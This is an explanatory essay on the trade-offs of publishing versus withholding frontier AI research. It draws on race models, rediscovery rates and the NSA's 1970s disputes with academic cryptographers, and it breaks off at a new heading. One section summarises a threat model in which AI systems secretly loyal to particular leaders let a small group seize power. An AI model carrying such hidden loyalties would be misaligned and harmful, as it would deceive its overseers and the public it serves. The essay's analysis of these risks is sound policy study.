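# Open publication of frontier AI research: a check on state control or a proliferation risk?

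## What open publication means, and the two claims made about it

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the research that produces them. Open publication of this research means making its findings available to anyone, in enough detail that a reader can check or reuse them. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used for both good and harm. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix those flaws and the people who exploit them.

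*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) described a field in which researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. They published for scholarly reasons, but also to show future employers what they could do, so companies that wanted to hire able young researchers had good reason to let them publish. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) found these norms still strong, though fear of misuse had led some people to ask whether the field should reconsider them. Practice has since shifted a long way. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that neither company would publish its methods (Anthropic,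 2026).

### What a researcher can publish or withhold

Bostrom described openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Unbundling AI Openness* applies the same idea to the parts of an AI system, arguing that weights, training data and architecture each affect security and control differently. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as an organisation's goals and forecasts. A laboratory could share either kind without the other.

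For research findings, six kinds of disclosure matter most.

| What a researcher can disclose | What others learn from it | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| That a result exists | A search of this kind has succeeded, so a similar one may be worth paying for | The method, and the means to find it |
| A measured capability | How well a model performs some task, such as finding software flaws | A model that performs as well |
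| A method | How the researchers reached the result | Skill, and often a great deal of computing power |
| Code | A working version of the method | Data and computing power |
| Model weights | The trained model itself, ready to run and alter | Hardware to run it on |
| A specific vulnerability | Where a particular system is weak | A way to exploit the weakness, which may be trivial or very hard to build |

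Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out who gains from the publication of insights, code and weights. A strong scientific insight matters most to capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less capable groups, because an expert can often rebuild it from a good paper. Weights, the numerical parameters set by training, matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run it. A company can release weights and still keep its research secret, because the release spreads an ability without necessarily revealing how the developer produced it.

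### Codes and code-breaking

Several of the best-documented attempts to restrict research concern encryption, which turns a message into text that only the holder of a key can read. In older systems, the sender and recipient had to share a secret key before they could write to each other. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. The method depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone has shown publicly, infeasible in the other. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from a product hundreds of digits long is far harder. RSA, one of the main traditional systems, relies on that difference. Key pairs also produce digital signatures, which the owner makes with the private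 key and anyone can verify with the public one.

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break codes. Mathematicians have not proved that the calculations codes rely on are hard, so confidence in a system grows as experts attack it and fail. Someone who finds a shortcut and keeps it secret can read the messages of people who still think they are safe. Publishing the shortcut warns users, but at the same time it shows attackers how to break the code.

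The consequences depend on how fast users can change systems. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, pointed out that the world is already moving from RSA and its relatives to "post-quantum" algorithms, which use different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at public cryptanalysis, since experts can still discard the weak candidates, unless AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on at once.

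Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published openly in July, described an attack that significantly weakens one such candidate, the post-quantum signature scheme HAWK, and another attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher with a single shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use. Outsiders could check such results, though some take more effort than others. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone can run the code for an attack like the one on HAWK and watch it recover keys from a weaker version of the scheme within hours. A subtler result such as the one on AES calls for a formal proof, and human experts must still confirm that the theorem proved is the intended one. The December announcement disclosed that a result existed but included neither code nor proof,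 so readers had to take the rest on trust.

### Ways to hold a finding back

A disclosure norm is a standing rule about what an organisation publishes, withholds or shares with selected parties. In computer security, the usual norm is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after a set time.

Staged release extends the idea to whole results or models, which a developer publishes in steps, checking for harm between steps. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. It held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University then replicated and published a version to show that partial publication was futile. Because the students could work from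 OpenAI's account of its method, their replication is weaker evidence than independent rediscovery, in which someone finds a withheld result without having been told it.

Under structured access, outsiders use or test a system on the developer's terms but never receive the system itself. The developer can monitor what they do and cut them off. The developer also decides who gets access, which is one reason people who fear monopoly distrust the arrangement.

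Pre-publication review means checking a manuscript for dangers before it is published, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the idea of such a risk assessment for AI work in areas of special concern, such as digital security, and asked whether researchers might share some results only with organisations that met standards of information security and ethics. It also stressed the good reasons to favour openness in research. In the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), researchers who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support pre-publication review.

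A government can go further by imposing prior restraint, a legal ban issued before publication. In the United States, the Patent Office can also issue a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention.

### The anti-monopoly claim and the proliferation claim

People who favour publication argue that it stops a government or company from monopolising dangerous knowledge and lets outsiders detect abuse. They fear power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain abilities that others can't match or check. They worry about companies as much as governments. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) warns that the big AI laboratories could close mathematical and scientific inquiry to all but a few well-connected people, and accuses them of building "a patronage system" around access to their models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by CSET, a research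 centre at Georgetown University, judged the near-term dangers of proprietary AI to be considerably greater than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open-source systems. LeCun was talking about models, and the argument needs some adjustment for research findings, because a paper alone doesn't give anyone a working system.

The detection half of the claim requires less disclosure than the monopoly half. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that if developers revealed more about the models they use only in-house, governments and third parties could better identify and track emerging risks. A regulator can act on a measured capability without seeing the method behind it, while a rival trying to match that capability would need the method and probably much else.

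If the anti-monopoly claim is right, more independent groups will use a published finding, and use it sooner, than a comparable finding that is withheld. Publication will also help outsiders uncover abuses they would otherwise have missed. It would count against the claim if the same few organisations were still the only ones able to use a finding after publication, because others lacked the computers, data or staff. It would also count against the claim if abuses came to light mainly through leaks, lawsuits and whistleblowers, and publication added little.

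The proliferation claim is that publication spreads dangerous abilities to states, groups or people who would otherwise lack them. The underlying idea is older than the AI debate. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) takes from Bostrom the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

This claim depends mostly on the words "who would otherwise lack them". *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) states that withholding an AI model delays only the actors that have no other route to a comparable capability. Those routes include doing the research oneself, stealing it, imitating a model by collecting its answers, buying access through a middleman, and waiting for a foreign release. The expected harm from publication therefore depends on how useful the finding is to each group and how long that group would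 have needed without it. For example, a state's code-breakers may gain nothing from a paper that a gang of extortionists could not have matched in ten years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the corresponding quantity for model releases "marginal risk", meaning the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Confirming the proliferation claim in a given case requires finding a group that gained a harmful ability from the publication, could use it, and had no other way to get it within the period that matters. If the group would have rediscovered or stolen the finding at about the same time, the publication changed little. Even a confirmed case does not settle whether to publish, because the same paper may have let defenders protect themselves.

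Both claims assume that publishing a finding gives more people a usable ability, so evidence for one need not count against the other. If a finding can be used only with a vast data centre, publishing it neither breaks a monopoly nor arms a criminal, and both claims fail except on detection. A journalist can still learn from a description of a finding without being able to apply it. If the finding takes little computing power to apply, both claims may hold for the same paper. The disagreement is then about who gains the ability and whether their having it does more good than harm.

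### Two meanings of "state capture"

In political science, the phrase refers to private interests gaining control over a government. In *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), the World Bank economists Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann used it for firms in formerly communist countries that shaped the rules to their own advantage, with considerable harm to society. Kaufmann notes in *State Capture Matters* that many scholars have since included state actors among the possible captors. Even in that wider use, the captors take control of how laws and policies are made.

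State capture of research is used here in the opposite sense, to mean that a government body gains control over who may do research, who learns the results and when. A funding agency with no rival, or a security service whose requests people are reluctant to refuse, might gain this control without a statute. Both kinds of capture can also occur together. If an AI company persuaded officials to restrict a finding mainly because the restriction hurt its competitors, the state would be controlling the research on the company's behalf.

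### What to look for in past restrictions

Four outcomes make past cases comparable: whether the secret held, whether the knowledge spread more slowly, who gained power, and what the restriction cost.

Whether a secret held depends on whom it was meant to be kept from. A finding can stay hidden from the public for decades while a foreign intelligence service reads it within months. How long secrecy delayed the spread of a finding is a separate question from whether it leaked. A secret that eventually leaks may still have delayed others by years, and even one that never leaks may have caused no delay if others rediscovered the finding straight away. To estimate the delay, a historian needs to know when others would have had the knowledge anyway, and independent rediscovery is the best clue to that date.

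Restricting publication can shift power to the agency that imposes the restriction, which may gain a lasting say over a field, or to a few companies cleared to see the research, which may get a head start on everyone else. It can also lead to abandoned projects, duplicated work and errors that outside readers would have caught, and it can harm defenders who do not know what they have to defend against.

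The surviving record understates how often secrecy works, because outsiders never hear of a secret that held completely, while a ban that fails in public becomes famous. Suppose governments impose 100 restrictions, of which 80 hold and 20 fail, and historians later learn of 8 of the 80 that held and 18 of the 20 that failed. Judging from those 26 cases, they would conclude that secrecy works less than a third of the time, when it worked 80% of the time.

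A history of secrecy can include only secrets that have come out. One recent case entered the record when VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that AI companies and the Trump administration had been privately discussing AI progress towards breaking encryption since the summer, and that the secret "held for months".

The distortion can also favour restriction, because its costs are hard to see. An unwritten paper leaves as little evidence as a kept secret, and officials who declassify old files can start with the flattering ones. Famous cases can therefore show how a restriction fails, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens. A register of every restriction imposed in some period, whatever the outcome, is better evidence of frequency than any number of anecdotes.

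## Theoretical arguments about when publishing helps and when it harms

### Spreading the benefits and tightening the race

Publishing AI research makes it harder for one developer to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI, but for the same reason it makes the race between developers closer. Bostrom's 2017 analysis centers on this trade-off. He argued that once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front, and a developer who stops to fix a problem may lose the lead.

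Suppose engineers can finish the controls for a very advanced system only after the rest of it works, and finishing them takes six months. A team with a year's lead can do this work and still come first, but a team with a month's lead can't. If enough teams are close to the front, at least one will probably go ahead without the controls. Bostrom made the same point about safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a team with a large enough lead can use it and still come first.

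Who gains from openness depends on what is scarce. If computing power is the bottleneck, publishing algorithms stops one lucky laboratory from pulling ahead with a secret idea, but influence then goes to whoever can already afford the computers. If computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could take the published work, add that idea and win the race. Bostrom therefore thought openness might raise or lower the influence of existing governments and large companies.

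Publishing findings long before advanced AI arrives hardly affects how close the race is at the end, because the findings would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore publish freely now and stop later. But as Bostrom noted, a developer who can stop later hasn't really committed to sharing anything, so publishing now may not prevent a monopoly, which was one of the main reasons to publish.

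Bostrom thought developers should share safety techniques, as long as doing so didn't reveal too much else. That condition can be hard to meet. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work can advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival more than oneself, or expose sensitive technology. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful to an army. Bostrom called his whole analysis tentative, but he leaned towards partial openness, in which outsiders could contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

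### What rivals know about each other

A race can also become more dangerous simply because the competitors learn how far along the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

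Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the laggard must drop its own to just below *s* − Δ to overtake, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its safety level to at most Δ/*e* without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader then publishes a method that halves the gap, its safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

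A team that knows only its own capability can't see a rival close behind. Strong teams can afford to be careful, so the winner takes a big risk only when every team is weak. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose the same level of safety, and none can tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

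| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five bitter rivals (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two milder rivals, with more to gain from cutting corners (*e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Each increase in knowledge makes a race between two bitter rivals more dangerous. If the rivalry is milder and teams can gain a lot by cutting corners, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. These results follow from a model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

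One of those assumptions is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a small lead improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are likely to decide the race. In the example they plotted, which assumes high enmity, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 in the score wins about 65% of the time. Below that point, public knowledge is safer because states that discover a wide gap compete less, and states that discover a narrow one gain too little from cutting corners. No one knows how decisive small leads are in AI.

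Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the model with Cold War races. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they didn't have, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Reliable information might have prevented some of that build-up, though unverified boasts didn't. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the US government that it was slightly behind and led it to speed up its own satellite programme. A few chosen cases can't confirm a model, and one fits badly. Emery-Xu and colleagues count South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a close race that secrecy kept calm, but they name no rival that was close behind.

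There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In an exploratory analysis, players took more risks after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, which fits the concern that close races are dangerous. But the experiment didn't vary what players knew about each other, so it can't show whether secrecy would have made anyone more careful.

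Publishing methods also helps laggards catch up, and models differ on whether that is dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states and finds that the shared risk can fall as a laggard catches up, if the rivalry is bitter enough. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. A leader that had already published everything would have no discoveries left to trade.

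### Who can use a finding, and who can fix the problem

The race models are about developers who take risks to win. Shevlane and Dafoe consider people who want to cause harm, and ask whether a publication would help them more than it helps the people defending against them.

The harm from publishing research depends on whether attackers can use the knowledge, as well as whether they would have had it anyway. They have to come across the research and understand it, and they may also need equipment or skills that the paper doesn't supply. Sometimes they can use defensive research for an attack, for instance by studying a detection system to learn how to evade it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but couldn't have made it themselves.

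The same considerations apply to defenders. Publication may also bring more people to work on a solution, but that only helps if a solution exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

By these tests, there is a good argument for coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such a flaw on their own.

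Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can fix. Some viruses have no vaccine, and knowing how to build a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

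In 2020, when much of the worry was about fake text and fake voices, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. By the same reasoning, however, publishing some newer work could reduce misuse on balance. If researchers publish an AI method for finding software flaws, for example, defenders can use it to find and patch flaws, provided they do so before attackers exploit them.

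Researchers often say that withholding a finding is useless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to disregard this and consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice makes sense for a community that can agree on a rule and keep to it, but a laboratory with no influence over its competitors might give up a publication and delay the finding by only a few weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and public oversight of research, so a paper that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

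### Why one optimist is enough

When several groups have the same finding, the one most optimistic about publishing it decides whether it is published. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this can lead to too much publication even if everyone means well.

Suppose ten laboratories have each made a finding that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each judges the matter independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty laboratories, it would be 88%. In general, with *N* laboratories that each have a probability *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

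The calculation depends on the laboratories making independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same evidence and advisers, they would tend to be wrong together. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10% however many laboratories there were. Real laboratories are probably somewhere in between.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The laboratories could vote and accept the majority's decision. If each of the ten again has an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring publication, at least six would do so only about once in 7,000 cases. If they can't consult each other, each could assume it is the most optimistic of the group and demand stronger evidence before it publishes. Consultation may be difficult because a laboratory may not know who else has the finding, and asking around may spread the information it wants to contain.

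The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If ten reviewers can each block a useful paper, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 65% chance that the paper never appears. The curse is therefore a reason to decide jointly, and it counts against a review system with many vetoes as much as against a single reckless laboratory.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history fits their theory poorly. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries, and few of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would have voted for him to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. They reply that scholars in the past may have been too deferential, so that the curse happened to correct for another bias. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical response, emphasizes this concession. The disagreement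 is about whether people who hold a finding are already too inclined to keep quiet, as they may well be in a company with trade secrets to protect.

### How long a withheld finding stays exclusive

Even if everyone who knows of a finding keeps it secret, someone else may discover it independently. The best figures on this come from research on software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the US research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They estimated that after a year other people had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile, according to CyberScoop.

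If the yearly chance of rediscovery is a constant *r*, the probability that a finding is still exclusive after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 5.7% a year, that probability falls to one half after 11.8 years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more rediscovery. At least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of the more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in its dataset, with shares ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system. These are shares of the whole dataset, not yearly rates. But if we use 12.7% a year to illustrate faster rediscovery, a vulnerability would have an even chance of being rediscovered within 5.1 years.

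The more outside teams search for a finding, the sooner one of them is likely to rediscover it. If *k* teams search independently and each has the same yearly chance *r* of success, the finding stays exclusive for *t* years with probability (1 − *r*)^(*kt*). The time until the chance of rediscovery reaches 50% is therefore 1/*k* of what it would be with one team.

| Outside teams searching | Years to even odds, at 5.7% per team per year | Years to even odds, at 12.7% per team per year |
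|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The RAND rate covers everyone except the stockpile's owners, so it would be too high for a single team searching the same software. The table shows the effect of the number of teams, and its figures in years are only illustrative.

A constant rate is also a simplification. At 5.7% a year, others would have found 56% of the flaws after 14 years, but the RAND figure was 40%, perhaps because people find the easy flaws first. On the other hand, Ablon and Bogart put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years, which would correspond to a constant rate of about 13.5% a year, so the estimate depends a good deal on how one measures it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about foreign agencies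 that find a flaw and say nothing, since a government could then wrongly believe that it alone knows about the flaw.

Rediscoveries also tend to come in clusters. The Heartbleed flaw, in software that protects much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for three years, and then two groups found it within days of each other. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries of flaws in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. People often seem to search the same places at the same time. AI laboratories with similar models and interests probably do so even more, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography. A half-life of a decade looks far too long for findings of that kind. The half-life would be shorter still once someone announced that a result existed.

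### When only a few people have the capability

Secrecy can also be dangerous because people with access to secret AI systems might use them to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that seizing a country has normally taken the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group might take power without their consent. The danger is greatest when the group has exclusive access to the most capable systems, or when the systems are loyal to particular leaders, perhaps secretly. The paper therefore recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies and be open about what their systems can do.

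On this view, publishing a method may do less good than disclosing a capability, because few organisations could afford to use the method to build a frontier model. But a legislature or a court could act on news that a company's AI can break into government networks.

Disclosing capabilities can also do harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it can make close and hostile rivals more reckless. Bostrom added that disclosure would help a government take over a leading AI project, since officials would know when and where to step in. He thought that publishing science and code would make a takeover harder, because it would spread the work across more organisations and countries and leave less for a government to seize. A company that reports its capabilities only to the executive branch might therefore reduce the danger of a corporate takeover while making state capture of research more likely.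 Telling the legislature and the public as well would make it harder for the executive to exploit the information alone.

### The case for one secure state project

Some people want the government to take charge of the most advanced AI research and keep it secret. Aschenbrenner (2024) made perhaps the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI companies can't protect their research from foreign intelligence services, that stolen algorithms could wipe out the American lead, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is too dangerous to leave to start-ups. A government with a secure lead could use part of it to make the technology safe, which is Bostrom's point about room to pause, applied to a country instead of a company.

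The theory gives the proposal some support, since Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams. In their model, five companies with moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5, µ = 2) that know each other's capabilities face a 45% chance of disaster. If they merged into two projects with the same enmity, the chance would fall to 23%. But if the two projects belonged to hostile states (*e* = 1), it would be 42%, which would remove nearly all of the benefit. Nationalising AI could easily create that hostility, since a government that takes over its AI companies gives other governments reason to fear what it will do with them.

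In a related objection, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one country made a bid for superintelligence, rival states would have good reason to sabotage it, so the country might never benefit from its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) disputes that states must race at all. In its model, two governments choose between pausing and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Self-interest alone can lead them to a moratorium, partly because neither can be certain of winning.

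Secrecy could also make a state project less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. It also argues that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Bostrom noted earlier that people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because tests of ability give clearer feedback. Outside critics can correct such optimism, but a closed project has few of them. A closed project would also give a small group control of the most capable systems, the situation *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about.

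A government could partly address this by keeping its methods secret while telling the legislature, outside experts and the public what its systems can do and how it plans to use them. This would keep most of the protection against theft that Aschenbrenner wants, but the government would have to accept some of the danger that arises when close rivals know each other's progress. Officials with the power to classify both kinds of information would also need a strong reason to release either.

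## Academic cryptography and the National Security Agency, 1975 to 1982

Until the 1970s, the United States government did most of the country's cryptography, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, kept the most advanced techniques secret. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes only a small commercial market outside the government. Then companies began sending money and personal records between computers, which gave people outside government a reason to study codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into the RSA encryption system. Over the next few years the NSA tried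 to influence what these researchers and others like them studied, patented and published.

### The dispute over research grants

The first arguments were about whether the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic science done at American universities, could legally fund cryptography. In June 1975 a researcher who worked with the NSA and held an NSF grant told the foundation that only the NSA could. Fred Weingarten, the official responsible, held up new grants in the field and asked the foundation's lawyers to check. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law and that the NSA's lawyers knew of none either. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes these memos and many of the letters that followed.

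Two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten said he had already looked into that, and the visitors said they would have to get a law passed. He agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals but refused to accept secret reviews, in which a reviewer would advise rejecting a proposal for reasons he couldn't reveal. Three weeks later Corry thanked the foundation for its help in considering the "security implications" of grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, told colleagues that he had agreed to no such thing. Pasta wrote back to Corry that the foundation would treat the NSA's comments like any other technical review and would send applicants unsigned copies on request.

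Seeing proposals early helped the NSA less than one might expect. Drawing on a declassified internal NSA history, Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) found in an article for *Stanford* magazine that the agency had reviewed and approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the history, the wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Reviewers have to guess what a proposed project will find, since even the researcher usually doesn't know.

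The dispute peaked in August 1980, when an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal, and called it an "interagency matter". The next day Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, phoned to offer him NSA money instead. Adleman didn't want it because he worried that the agency might classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected, and he saw no way to appeal.

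Inman told the journal *Science* that the NSA wanted to start its own grants programme, and that proposals from Adleman and Rivest looked like good ones to begin with. But according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), he had warned in his letters to the foundation that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security.

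The foundation approved Adleman's grant that December under a new condition that he show the foundation any results that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and other experts at the same time. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the foundation had agreed on different wording. The White House decided that both the foundation and the NSA would continue to fund cryptography.

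Pierce (1984) concluded in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the NSA had gained control of the foundation's cryptography grants. That seems too strong, since the foundation kept the final decision and funded both men. The NSA did gain early access to proposals, and the government gained a right it had not previously claimed, to delay some results.

### The Meyer letter

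In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the institute that its journals and a coming conference might violate American arms-export rules. The rules covered cryptographic devices and technical information about them, and Meyer treated publishing such information as exporting it. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that he had acted on his own.

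Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had work to present at the conference, so Hellman wrote a memo to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, asking what to do. He conceded that secrecy had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed good codes too, and that a lack of them was itself a danger to the country. He also wrote that he had tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff wouldn't tell him which topics to avoid.

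Schwartz thought it was legal to publish, although a prosecutor might try to use the arms-export law. He advised against letting the students, Merkle and Pohlig, speak. They weren't Stanford employees, so the university might have trouble justifying their legal costs, and a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. Hellman recalled him saying that Stanford would defend them, but "we can't go to jail for you". The students wanted to speak anyway until they talked to their families. On 10 October, at Cornell University, they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action.

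Even a letter with no official backing made people cautious. Kahn (1979), a historian of codes, reports in *Cryptology Goes Public* that IEEE officials urged authors to clear their papers with the government, and that MIT temporarily stopped distributing a paper on public-key encryption. But *Scientific American* had already described RSA in its August issue, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. Justice Department lawyers later advised privately that applying the export rules to such research was unconstitutional.

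### Two secrecy orders

The government had more power over inventors who wanted patents, because the Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order whenever a defence agency asked for one. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented a device to protect computers from intruders, and in October 1977 a foundation attached to the university applied for a patent on it. On 21 April 1978 Davida received an order forbidding him to tell anyone but federal agents about the invention, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason or end date, and it provided no way to appeal.

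Obeying the order would have been difficult. Davida told Congress that he first heard of it by telephone, with several students in the room. His department's secretary might already have sent the technical report to anyone who had asked for a copy, yet he was supposed to name everyone who had received it. He worried about having to prove that he hadn't leaked his own work. The university protested, newspapers in three countries covered the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 15 June. Inman blamed a middle-level employee and said that the material had already appeared in the open literature.

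The other order covered a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio, which a group led by Carl Nicolai of Seattle had invented and hoped to sell for about $100. Inman had authorised this order himself. His staff had disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he thought that the NSA should "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, again after a public outcry, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman then required a board of senior staff to approve any request for a secrecy order.

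These cases are well known because the inventors fought the orders. At the start of 1978 there were 4,109 secrecy orders in force on inventions of all kinds, and the public never heard about most of them. Inman testified in 1980 that the NSA had cancelled 62 of its orders in one recent year and kept seven, six of which covered inventions more than 40 years old. Secrecy orders could last for decades if nobody challenged them.

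### What the NSA feared

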